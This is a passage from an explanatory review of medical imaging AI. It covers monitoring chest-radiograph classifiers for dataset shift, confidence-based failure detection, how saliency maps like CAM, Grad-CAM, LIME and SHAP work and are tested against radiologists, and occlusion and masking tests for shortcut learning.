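Developers would also like to predict performance at new hospitals before they have any images from them. In 2024, Ong Ly and colleagues, cited by Chapagai and colleagues, published a method for estimating generalization without external data. Their study linked poor generalization to shortcut learning. Developers could learn from such an estimate that their internal results are too optimistic, but it cannot replace a local test.

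Labelling a few images can make monitoring much more informative. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the batch classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, then checking the disease classifier's predictions on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with far fewer labels than the whole batch would need. Because these images are chosen for being unusual, a hospital also needs to label a random sample to estimate overall performance.

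### Finding individual wrong predictions

Two-sample tests compare groups of images, so they give little information about whether the prediction for one patient is correct. Half the images in a batch may come from an unfamiliar scanner and still be classified correctly, and a classifier can make mistakes when the data have not shifted. Failure detection methods instead give each prediction a confidence score, so that a hospital can send the least certain ones to a radiologist.

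Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence by the margin, which is the distance in log odds between a score and the operating threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a score of 0.90 has a margin of 3.0 and a score of 0.35 has a margin of 0.2. To test the measure, they calculated an AUC for how well the margin ranks correct decisions above wrong ones.

For positive calls, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.69 across their two networks and three test collections. Confidence therefore helped somewhat in identifying errors, but wrong calls often had higher confidence than correct ones. Comparing the scores for an image and its mirror image worked about as well on the Stanford radiographs, and adding a measure from saliency maps did not meaningfully improve the results.

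In Hanoi, the DenseNet-121 made 1,160 positive calls, of which 656 were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered the share of wrong calls from 56.6% to 42.1%. By calculation, the half sent for review would contain about 412 false alarms and 168 correct calls, while the half the hospital kept would still contain about 244 false alarms. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of predictions kept, so a hospital can compare this trade-off at different levels of review.

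Shortcuts can make a classifier more confident in wrong predictions. Suppose a healthy patient's lungs give log odds of disease of −2, but the classifier adds a source term of 3.75 because the image resembles those from a high-prevalence hospital. The total is 1.75, or a probability of 85%. The classifier would be more confident in this false alarm than in a real case to which it assigned a probability of 73%.

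More elaborate confidence measures have brought little improvement. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine measures on six medical datasets, using test images from the same sources as the training images. None of the advanced methods consistently beat the simplest one, which uses the highest class probability as the confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* also found this baseline best overall in a large study of image classifiers. Chapagai and colleagues cite a large 2026 evaluation by Steinmetz and colleagues as evidence that no measure consistently beats simple baselines on biomedical images under realistic shifts either.

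Models that state their confidence in words or numbers have similar problems. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on whether slices of brain MRI showed a tumour. No confidence threshold gave a set of answers that met a target error rate of 5%. At a target of 10%, one model could keep its answers for about a quarter of the slices.

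In all eight models, the relationship between confidence and correctness reversed between tumour patients and healthy volunteers. This can happen if a model's confidence depends mainly on which answer it gives. A model that is more confident when it reports a tumour will seem reliable among tumour patients, but its most confident answers will be wrong among healthy people. Hospitals therefore have to test a confidence threshold on the population where they will use it. Even if all the answers the threshold selects in that test are correct, they need at least 59 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate among such answers is below 5%.

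### Monitoring requirements after release

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring a device after release. As Koch and colleagues explain, Article 83 requires a surveillance system that tracks the device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime. The manufacturer must use the findings to update its assessment of benefits and risks and take corrective action where necessary. Article 84 requires a surveillance plan, and Articles 85 and 86 cover the reports.

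None of these articles prescribes a test for dataset shift. Koch and colleagues propose such tests as one part of the system. If a test raised an alarm, the manufacturer would investigate the cause and decide whether performance could fall or the hospital's use no longer matches the intended one. If corrective action is necessary, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities and the notified body, the organisation that assesses devices for the European market. For the United States, Koch and colleagues point to guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices and to predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device.

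A manufacturer that monitors many hospitals together could miss a problem at one of them. If one of 20 equally busy hospitals replaces its scanner, only 5% of the combined images change. The output test of Rabanser and colleagues detected just over half of shifts even when 10% of 1,000 images changed. A hospital should ask the manufacturer whether it tests each site separately and how it obtains the local labels needed to detect a fall in performance.

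## How saliency maps are made and how they are tested

A shift alarm or a confidence score doesn't show a radiologist which part of an image led to a positive call, so many developers display a saliency map, a heatmap of what contributed to the classifier's score. According to Chapagai and colleagues, this practice assumes that readers will notice when a classifier has relied on the wrong part of the image. The methods for making these maps compute different quantities, and each omits something a reader might expect to see.

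### Input gradients

The most direct method calculates the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which is how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* traces the use of gradients for saliency maps to this method. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel of a 320 by 320 radiograph, so the map has the same resolution as the image.

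Developers often plot only the size of each derivative, which hides whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score. A derivative also describes only very small changes. Suppose a feature's response to a white patch in the lung has already reached its maximum. Making the patch slightly darker changes nothing, so the derivative is zero, even though removing the patch would lower the score a lot. A later method, integrated gradients, reduces this problem by averaging the derivatives over a series of images from a blank one to the real one, but it takes much longer to compute.

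### Class activation maps

A class activation map (CAM) uses the last grid of features instead of the pixels. In the DenseNet-121 described at the start, the log odds *z* are a constant *b* plus a weighted sum of 1,024 features, each averaged over a grid of 10 by 10 positions. The CAM applies the same weights before the averaging. At position *u*, where the first feature has the value *A*₁(*u*), the map's value is

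*M*(*u*) = *w*₁*A*₁(*u*) + *w*₂*A*₂(*u*) + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*A*₁₀₂₄(*u*)

This gives a grid of 100 numbers, one for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the radiograph and blends neighbouring values. The smooth contours a reader sees come from this enlargement and contain no finer detail than the original grid.

The map has an exact relationship to the score. If the grid has *N* positions, the values of the first feature add up to *N* times its average, *Na*₁, and the same holds for every other feature. Adding up the whole map therefore gives

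sum of *M*(*u*) = *w*₁*Na*₁ + *w*₂*Na*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*Na*₁₀₂₄ = *N*(*z* − *b*)

A grid of 2 by 2 positions is enough to see the consequence. Suppose two radiographs produce these maps:

| Position | First radiograph | Second radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| Lung with a white patch | 6 | 0 |
| Other lung | 2 | 0 |
| Corner with a laterality marker | 0 | 6 |
| Other corner | 0 | 2 |

The values in each map add up to 8, so *z* − *b* is 8/4, or 2, for both radiographs. If *b* is −1, both radiographs have log odds of 1 and a score of 0.73. The evidence comes from the lungs in one radiograph and from the corners in the other, but nobody could tell that from the score.

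The identity also limits what the map can add. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score rather than an independent measurement of the decision. A radiologist who sees a high score and then a map with large values has seen the same evidence twice. The map adds only the location of that evidence, and the location is approximate because each position in the last grid draws on a wide area of the image. A marker can therefore raise the map's values outside its own block.

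The way developers display a map can hide its total. *CheXpedition* (2020) multiplied each map by the predicted probability, so confident predictions looked brighter. Other researchers rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, so a map for a patient with almost no evidence of disease has the same brightest red as a map for an obvious case.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks that do not end in average pooling and a linear layer. It takes the derivative of the score with respect to each feature at each position, averages the derivatives over the positions, and uses the average as that feature's weight. It then adds up the weighted features at each position and replaces negative sums with zero.

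In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, the derivative for the first feature is *w*₁/*N* at every position. Grad-CAM is then the CAM divided by *N*, without its negative values. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs and found that, after rescaling, the two calculations agreed to within 0.00002 on maps with a peak of about 31.

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which discards evidence against the disease. If a CAM has the values 6, 2, 4 and −4, they add up to 8, and *z* − *b* is 2. Before the division by *N*, Grad-CAM shows 6, 2, 4 and 0, which add up to 12. The reader sees three areas that raised the score but can't see that the fourth lowered it.

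Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their transformer, ViT-B/16, using the features of its 400 patches just before the last attention operation. The patches form a 20 by 20 grid, which is finer than DenseNet-121's. But earlier layers have already mixed information from all the patches, so the features stored for one patch may not describe that part of the image. The maps were nearly uniform across the radiograph.

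### LIME and SHAP

LIME works without access to the network's features. It divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, hides a random selection of them and records the network's score. After many repetitions, it fits a linear formula that predicts the score based on which superpixels were visible. The weight of each superpixel in that formula becomes its value on the map. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each radiograph and set the hidden superpixels to zero.

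In an invented example, an image has only two parts, a patch of lung and a marker. The log odds are 5 when both are visible, 3 with only the lung, and 0 with only the marker or with neither. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting linear formula gives the lung a weight of 4 and the marker a weight of 1. It cannot represent that the marker has an effect only when the lung is visible. LIME discards such interactions, along with any detail smaller than a superpixel.

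SHAP divides the score using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. It adds the parts of the image in every possible order and averages how much each part changes the score. If the lung is added first, it raises the score by 3, and the marker then raises it by 2. If the marker is added first, the score stays the same, and the lung then raises it by 5. The averages are 4 for the lung and 1 for the marker, which add up to the full difference of 5. With two parts, the weights match LIME's, but with three or more the two methods can disagree.

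An image with 20 parts has more than a million combinations of visible and hidden parts, so SHAP software estimates the averages. The version that Chapagai and colleagues used produces a value for each pixel. For each sample, it picks a random background radiograph and a random point between that radiograph and the patient's, takes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference in pixel values. The map is the average of 100 such samples, drawn from 50 background radiographs. A pixel that is equally bright in the patient's image and in every background image gets a value of zero, however the network uses it, so changing the background set can change the map.

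The amount of computation required also affects which method developers choose. One pass through DenseNet-121 yields the CAMs for all 14 findings. Chapagai and colleagues computed LIME and SHAP for no more than 500 radiographs at each hospital because both methods are computationally demanding. They kept only the positive values from both.

### Tests that need no radiologist

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), cited by Chapagai and colleagues, tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, which erases what the network learned, and found that some kinds of map barely changed. A map that looks the same after this replacement cannot describe what the network learned, even if its outlines are convincing.

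Chapagai and colleagues repeated the test on 200 NIH radiographs, using the Spearman correlation to compare Grad-CAM maps from before and after randomization. The correlation is 1 if the positions have the same order from weakest to strongest in both maps, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Randomized part | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.030 | −0.125 |
| Final layer and last block | −0.006 | 0.154 |

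Both DenseNet-121 and the transformer pass. The test is easy for DenseNet-121 because the final layer's weights are the multipliers in the CAM formula, so changing them almost has to change the map. Passing doesn't show that the map describes the network correctly, although a failure would rule a method out.

A repeatability test checks whether two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same images, produce similar maps for the same patient. A robustness test checks whether a map stays much the same after a slight change to the image. Chapagai and colleagues cite Arun and colleagues (2021) and Zhang and colleagues (2024) as evidence that several methods fail tests of localization, robustness and repeatability.

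Gradients can be fragile because a small change in feature values can change which feature determines the score. Suppose the score is the larger of two feature values, 1.00 for the left lung and 0.99 for the right. The derivative is 1 for the left lung and 0 for the right, so the map highlights only the left. If the right lung's value rises by 0.02, the score rises from 1.00 to 1.01, but the highlight moves entirely to the right lung.

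Different methods also produce different maps for the same prediction. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and correlated the results across positive predictions. For DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.79 depending on the hospital, while LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.51 to 0.61), and Grad-CAM agreed with neither (0.08 to 0.22). The methods compute different things, so these differences don't prove that one of them is wrong. But a radiologist usually sees a single map and would not know that another method highlights a different area.

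Later work on transformers gives more reason to be cautious about saliency maps. Chapagai and colleagues cite two such studies. Panboonyuen (2026) found that Grad-CAM was less faithful for transformers than for convolutional networks on lung CT scans, and Nishankar and colleagues (2026) found that a ranking of methods based on convolutional networks does not reliably hold for transformers.

Some researchers build maps for transformers from the attention weights instead. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) compares one such method with Grad-CAM in a study where three radiologists rated how useful the maps were. The 160 maps included ten random ones and ten drawn from the correct outlines, as low and high reference points for the ratings. A map that radiologists find useful could still misrepresent the classifier.

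### Measuring agreement with a radiologist

Researchers usually score a map by comparing it with a radiologist's outline of the finding. The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of findings for which the map's highest point falls inside the outline.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the area highlighted by the map with the area inside the outline. The tester keeps the part of the map above a chosen cut-off, then divides the area it shares with the outline by the total area the two cover. If the outline encloses 1,000 pixels, the highlighted region covers 2,000 and they share 600, the IoU is 600 / 2,400, or 0.25. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0.

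The two measures can conflict. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, show a pleural effusion where the map's IoU is only 0.078 but its peak is a hit. They also show a case where a radiologist's outline has an IoU of 0.682 but the point the radiologist marked is a miss.

A 2022 study compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on CheXpert images. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, providing a human score to compare with the maps' scores. The maps came from ensembles of 30 networks. The main comparison used only images that the ensemble had correctly called positive.

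Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best of the methods but still did worse than the radiologists. Its average IoU was about a quarter lower than theirs, and its average hit rate was 29% lower. Its hit rate was significantly lower for seven of the ten findings and significantly higher for none. Its IoU was lower for five findings and higher for two, atelectasis and consolidation. The gap was largest for small findings with complex shapes.

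Good classification did not guarantee good localization. The ensemble detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the saliency map's peak landed on the device in only 36% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether a low hit rate is the fault of the saliency method or the network. If a network relies on a marker in the corner of the image, an accurate map will highlight the marker and count as a miss. A low hit rate is therefore a reason to distrust the classifier and its map as a pair.

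Chapagai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with the two networks they had trained on ChestX-ray14. Across 520 findings in Stanford images, the peak of the Grad-CAM map was a hit for 58% with DenseNet-121 and 38% with ViT-B/16, compared with 89% for radiologists. In the Hanoi images, where the reference was a box instead of an outline, the networks' hit rates were 33% and 22%.

Results also varied greatly by finding. DenseNet-121's saliency maps correctly located 96% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images but only 5% of pleural thickening in the Hanoi images. The transformer's maps never peaked on an infiltration or a pneumothorax in the NIH images.

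Saporta and colleagues had also found that Grad-CAM localized better when the ensemble was more confident. DenseNet-121 fits that pattern in Chapagai and colleagues' Stanford results, with a hit rate of 69% for findings it called positive and 54% for all outlined findings. The transformer's hit rate was lower for findings it called positive (15%) than for all outlined findings (37%), so a hospital can't assume that a pattern in a convolutional network's maps will also appear in a transformer's.

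### Boxes of the same size in the wrong place

A saliency map can score well without reflecting anything specific to the patient, because many findings appear in much the same place in everyone. Eye-movement studies have a similar problem because radiologists look at the lungs on every chest radiograph. Some measures used in these studies, called shuffled metrics, correct for this by using gaze recorded on other images. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, compared Grad-CAM maps with the gaze of five radiologists. On one shuffled metric, the maps agreed with the radiologists about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. The comparison combined all findings, so it does not show that a map for a particular disease highlights the area affected by that disease.

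Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of a localization score comes from a finding's typical position alone. ChestX-ray14 includes 984 boxes that radiologists drew around eight kinds of finding. Qiu turned each saliency map into a box and counted it as a success if its intersection over union (IoU) with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1. For every predicted box, Qiu also scored three control boxes of the same size: one shifted from the predicted position, one placed at random and one at the centre of the image. Qiu used the highest-scoring of the three as the control for each finding.

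With DenseNet-121, CAM succeeded for 48% of boxes, averaged over the eight findings, and its control for 37%. Grad-CAM succeeded for 53%, and its control for 36%. Placing a box of the right size without using the map was therefore enough to achieve most of each score.

The cardiomegaly cases gave no evidence that CAM can locate disease, because the heart lies near the middle of every chest radiograph and a fixed box of the size CAM produced counted as a success in every case. This result uses a looser measure, the shared area divided by the area of the predicted box alone. On that measure, removing cardiomegaly lowered CAM's average from 49% to 42%.

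Grad-CAM located only 13% of nodules on the looser measure. But in each of three training runs, the map and its control had different results for seven to ten boxes, and the map was correct every time. A low score can therefore contain real information about position, which the perfect score for cardiomegaly does not.

Qiu counted a finding as beating its control only if the difference was significant in all three training runs after correction for multiple tests. The table gives the counts for DenseNet-121 at an IoU of 0.1, excluding findings for which the control reached the ceiling. The second collection is the set of Stanford images that Saporta and colleagues used.

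| Source of the boxes | ChestX-ray14 | Stanford images |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 of 7 | 3 of 10 |
| Radiologists | – | 7 of 8 |

CAM and Grad-CAM beat their controls on two to four of the seven findings in ChestX-ray14 across three convolutional networks and both overlap measures. These counts are probably too low because Qiu picked the strongest control using the same boxes as the test, which made the test harder to pass, and because some findings had only 79 boxes.

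The radiologists' result shows that the controls can be beaten, but it is less reliable than it looks. Qiu treated the outlines drawn by Saporta and colleagues' three benchmark radiologists as predictions and the two reference radiologists' outlines as the truth. Swapping the roles lowered the count from 7 of 8 to 4 of 8, only one more than CAM's count. The comparison also included only findings that both groups had marked, which made the radiologists' task easier.

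Although both groups had received the same instructions, the benchmark outlines had a median area 68% that of the reference outlines. This may help explain why Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for consolidation in the earlier study, since a loose heatmap can match a generous outline better than a tight outline can.

### How the rule for drawing a box changes the result

To get a box from a map, a tester keeps the positions above a cut-off and draws a rectangle around the largest connected region. By convention, the cut-off is 0.5, halfway between the map's lowest and highest values. Qiu varied the cut-off and measured the effect across all 984 boxes. The resulting percentages give each box equal weight, so they differ slightly from the averages over findings.

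| Map | Cut-off | Median box area relative to the radiologist's | IoU at least 0.1 | IoU at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.50 | 5.9 times | 53% | 14% |
| CAM | 0.75 | 1.5 times | 59% | 6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.8 times | 57% | 12% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.4 times | 58% | 5% |

A higher cut-off makes the boxes smaller. With the same network and the same CAM maps, raising the cut-off increased the success rate on the lenient measure but more than halved it on the strict one. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the cut-off.

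Much of the apparent difference between CAM and Grad-CAM probably comes from this step. Qiu's networks end in average pooling and a linear layer, so their Grad-CAM should be the CAM without its negative values. In the earlier example with the values 6, 2, 4 and −4, the midpoint of the CAM's range is 1, so three positions remain. Grad-CAM runs from 0 to 6, so its midpoint is 3, only two positions remain, and the same evidence gives a smaller box. When the cut-offs give boxes of similar size, the two methods have almost the same success rates.

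The rule for choosing which region to box can also decide the result when a map has several separate highlights. It matters less for CAM, because a CAM usually has one broad highlight. Qiu tried drawing the box around the region that contains the map's peak, or around everything above the cut-off, and these changes moved CAM's success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

### Better overlap and lower faithfulness

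Qiu also built a map that agreed better with the radiologists. It combines the CAM with a second map that marks unusual parts of the image. The second map comes from a separate network, pretrained on radiographs without disease labels. For each patch of the image, this network finds the most similar patch at the same position among 1,000 reference radiographs and records how different the two are. Qiu rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them. The product, called PACE, is high only where the CAM shows evidence for the finding and the anatomy looks unusual.

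The second map on its own is made without the classifier, yet it succeeded for 50% of boxes at an IoU of 0.1, averaged over findings, compared with 48% for CAM and 53% for Grad-CAM. Good overlap with the radiologists' boxes is therefore weak evidence that a map describes what the classifier used. Qiu's tests do not establish that the methods are equally good.

With DenseNet-121, PACE succeeded for 60% of boxes and beat its control on six of the seven findings. Part of its advantage comes from drawing smaller boxes. Across all 984 boxes, PACE led CAM by 11 percentage points at the usual cut-off and by 5 points when the boxes were similar in size.

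Qiu measured faithfulness by hiding small parts of each image in turn and correlating the changes in the classifier's score with the map. A higher correlation means the map better shows which parts of the image affect the score.

| Map | ChestX-ray14 | Stanford images |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PACE | 0.15 | 0.14 |

PACE came last in both collections, and with the two other networks that Qiu tested on ChestX-ray14. It did poorly because half of the product comes from a network that has no influence on the classifier's score. Choosing the map that agreed best with radiologists would therefore have meant choosing PACE, the one that describes the classifier least well. None of the correlations is high, so even CAM is only a rough guide to the regions that change the score.

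Grad-CAM can also fail on a transformer. When Qiu ran it on EVA-X-B, a published transformer for chest radiographs, it produced a completely flat map for 406 of the 984 boxes. CAM still worked because this transformer averages its patch features before a linear layer, so Qiu could adapt the CAM formula to it exactly.

Qiu recommends CAM to readers who want to know why a network made a prediction, and PACE to those who want the region that contains the finding. The second recommendation is less well supported. Qiu used the same ChestX-ray14 boxes to choose PACE's design and to measure its success, and with either of the other two rules for drawing boxes, PACE did worse than both CAM and Grad-CAM. On the Stanford images, with every setting unchanged, PACE beat Grad-CAM by 4 percentage points and lost to CAM by 6.

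## How occlusion and masking tests work

To measure faithfulness, a tester hides parts of an image to find out which ones affect the classifier's score. In patch occlusion, the tester moves a small patch across one image and records the change in score at each position, which produces a map for one patient. In region masking, the tester hides a whole anatomical region, such as the lungs, in every test image and measures the AUC again, which shows how well the classifier performs on the dataset without that region.

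### Moving a patch across one image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used patch occlusion to test whether a classifier of everyday photographs recognised objects or only their surroundings. They moved a gray square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label.

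For a radiograph, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the log odds, *z*.
2. Cover one square patch and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new log odds from *z* and record the difference at that position. A positive difference means that the hidden patch supported the finding.
4. Move the patch by a fixed distance, called the stride, and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

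If the image is *W* pixels on each side, the patch *p* pixels and the stride *s* pixels, the number of positions is ((*W* − *p*)/*s* + 1)². An image of 320 by 320 pixels with a patch and stride of 20 needs 16², or 256, extra runs. Halving the stride gives a smoother map but raises the number of runs to 31², or 961.

A patch much smaller than the diseased area leaves most of it visible, so the score may hardly change anywhere. A very large patch produces a clear drop in the score but gives only a rough location for the cause.

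The fill value can also affect the result. Zeiler and Fergus used gray, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later version that uses random pixel values. No single shade is neutral on a chest radiograph. Air looks dark and fluid looks white, so a black patch over diseased lung can resemble healthy lung, and a gray patch over healthy lung can resemble disease.

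Recording log odds avoids a distortion in probabilities, which can fall by very different amounts when a patch removes the same amount of evidence. If a patch lowers the log odds from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. If it lowers them from 0.5 to −1.5, the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.18.

Patch occlusion measures the effect of a large change, so it can reveal evidence that a gradient misses. For example, a gradient can miss a white patch when a feature's response to it has already reached its maximum.

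### Comparing the record with a saliency map

To measure faithfulness, the tester ranks the positions once by saliency value and once by the drop in log odds, then calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. An invented example with five positions shows the calculation.

| Position | Saliency | Rank | Drop in log odds | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
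| Right lung | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Heart | 0.4 | 3 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Laterality marker | 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Empty corner | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0 | 5 |

The rank differences are −1, −1, −1, 3 and 0, and their squares add up to 12. With *n* positions, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 12/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), which is 0.40 for five. This is higher than any correlation Qiu measured, even though the map gives little weight to the marker, which affects the score most. A hospital should therefore check the positions with the largest drops as well as the overall correlation.

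Sadanandan and Behzadan (*Attention Without Grounding*, 2026) applied an occlusion test to vision-language models that answer questions about chest radiographs. They hid each of 256 patches in turn and compared each patch's influence on the model's output with its attention weight, which developers often display as an explanation. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the correlations on PadChest images were −0.098, −0.050 and −0.168, so the areas that received the most attention tended to matter slightly less than the others. On VinDr-CXR images, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.07. Attention was therefore a poor guide to influence in both collections.

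Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but 99.1% of its answers were the same when it received only the text. Hiding patches therefore had almost no effect, and a correlation between such small changes means little. A tester should check that the model uses the image at all before interpreting a correlation.

The correlation also depends on how the tester treats patches that raise the score when hidden. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured a correlation of −0.098 for the base version of MedGemma when they counted such patches as negative, and −0.263 when they counted only the size of the change.

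Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary chest radiograph classifiers as positive controls. Qiu cites correlations of 0.209 and 0.170 for them, but 0.209 is the share of the DenseNet-121's saliency that falls inside radiologists' outlines. The evidence that ordinary classifiers' saliency maps correlate positively with patch occlusion therefore comes from Qiu's own measurements.

A related test reveals an image piece by piece in the order given by the saliency map. If the map is faithful, the classifier's score should rise faster than when the pieces are revealed in a random order. For the DenseNet-121, the area under the score curve was 0.690 with the map's order and 0.666 with a random one, a small but statistically significant difference. Removing pieces instead gives a deletion curve. Qiu found that rankings of saliency methods by this measure changed with the network's design.

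*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests explanations by altering anatomical regions and finds that existing methods often miss the evidence behind a model's answer.

### Hiding a region in every image

Masking the lungs tests whether a pneumonia classifier still performs well when it can't see the disease, and masking everything else tests whether it performs well from the lungs alone. Suppose four classifiers each have an AUC of 0.93 on full images.

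| Classifier | AUC, lungs hidden | AUC, background hidden | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.91 | It needs the lungs, and the lungs are enough |
| B | 0.89 | 0.55 | It can do without the lungs, and may be unable to use them alone |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | Either region is enough for a fairly good ranking |
| D | 0.55 | 0.56 | It needs both regions, or the masks disrupt it |

Classifier A has the most reassuring pattern, but its result shows only where the useful information is. That information could be the disease or a trace left by the scanner in the lung area. Classifier B's result strongly suggests a shortcut, provided the masks hid all the disease and did not disrupt the network.

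Classifier C shows why the loss of AUC is a poor measure of a region's contribution. Suppose that the lungs and the background supply independent evidence, normally distributed with equal variance, and that each alone gives an AUC of 0.85. Together they give an AUC of 0.93, so hiding either one lowers the AUC by only 0.08, although each supplies half the evidence.

The AUC is more informative here than accuracy at the original threshold, because a mask may shift every patient's score without changing the ranking.

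### COVID-19 collections without the lungs

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested how much a network could learn from COVID-19 datasets without seeing the disease. They used images from the NIH, Stanford, a collection of children's radiographs and a public COVID-19 repository with 144 frontal images. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a central square 240, 270 or 300 pixels wide. The largest square covers 69% of a square radiograph and hides most of the lungs.

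They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which collection each image came from. With the largest square, its AUC was 0.928 for distinguishing the COVID-19 repository from the NIH collection and at least 0.987 for every other pair. With the smallest square, AUCs were still between 0.921 and 0.997 after they cropped the top and bottom of the images and evened out the contrast.

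Most early studies took all their COVID-19 images from this repository, so Maguolo and Nanni's result shows that a shortcut to the diagnosis was available outside the centre of the image. Like other source-prediction tests, it does not show that any published classifier used the shortcut.

In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from others, but drew the non-COVID-19 test images from a collection left out of training. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH collection left out, 0.62 with Stanford's and as low as 0.36 with the children's. The networks labelled nearly everything COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the networks had learned to recognise the two negative collections used in training, and that the children's images resembled those collections even less than the COVID-19 images did.

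In *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024) trained six COVID-19 classifiers on a dataset with 184 COVID-19 images from public sources and 5,000 negative images from Stanford, then tested them on three external datasets. For the masking test, they covered the lungs in the internal test images with a black box, and as a control they placed a black box at a random position.

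Three of the six networks were DenseNet-121 models with different pretraining. One was pretrained only on ImageNet. Another was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to detect pneumonia in NIH radiographs. The third used weights from Wehbe and colleagues, who had trained on NIH radiographs and a private set with more than 3,000 COVID-19 images. In the table, the external AUC is the average over the three external datasets.

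| Network | Internal | External | Random box | Lungs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.619 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.629 | 0.726 | 0.597 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet-121, Wehbe | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.646 | 0.982 | 0.910 |
| Four-layer network | 0.840 | 0.555 | 0.781 | 0.761 |

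The ImageNet network's AUC fell by 0.327 on external images, but hiding the lungs lowered it by only 0.040 compared with the random box. The Wehbe network's AUC fell by 0.088 on external images and by 0.250 when the lungs were hidden. Pretraining on radiographs was therefore associated with a smaller drop at new hospitals and more reliance on the lungs. Haynes and colleagues conclude that this pretraining discourages networks from learning shortcuts.

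The network pretrained only on NIH radiographs is weaker evidence for this. Its internal AUC was 0.629, so it had learned little from the COVID-19 dataset, including shortcuts, and its performance could not fall much further. The Wehbe network had seen many additional COVID-19 images, which may explain part of its advantage. But those images alone do not account for its external AUC of 0.793, because the original Wehbe weights averaged only 0.612 on the external datasets before further training.

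Haynes and colleagues also say that the ImageNet network relied almost exclusively on features outside the lungs. The test can't establish this, because classifier C in the invented example would also keep most of its AUC with the lungs hidden. The results support only the narrower claim that the network could distinguish the internal classes well without the lungs.

The size of the drop was also a poor guide to external performance. DarkCovidNet's AUC fell by 0.157 when the lungs were hidden, more than the NIH network's 0.144, yet its external AUC was the lowest of all. Its remaining AUC of 0.842 was a clearer sign of poor external performance. Networks that kept an AUC above 0.75 without the lungs all had an external average below 0.65, although six networks are too few to establish a rule.

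### Masking in chest radiographs and retinal photographs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect five findings in 93,203 PadChest radiographs, and glaucoma in the 1,345 retinal photographs of the Chákṣu collection. For each task, they trained separate networks on full images, images without the region of interest (the lungs or optic disc) and images with only that region. They repeated both kinds of masking with a rectangle in place of the region's exact outline.

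Networks trained and tested on the radiographs with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every finding. For pneumonia, a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60. The area outside the rectangle therefore contained more predictive information than those three facts.

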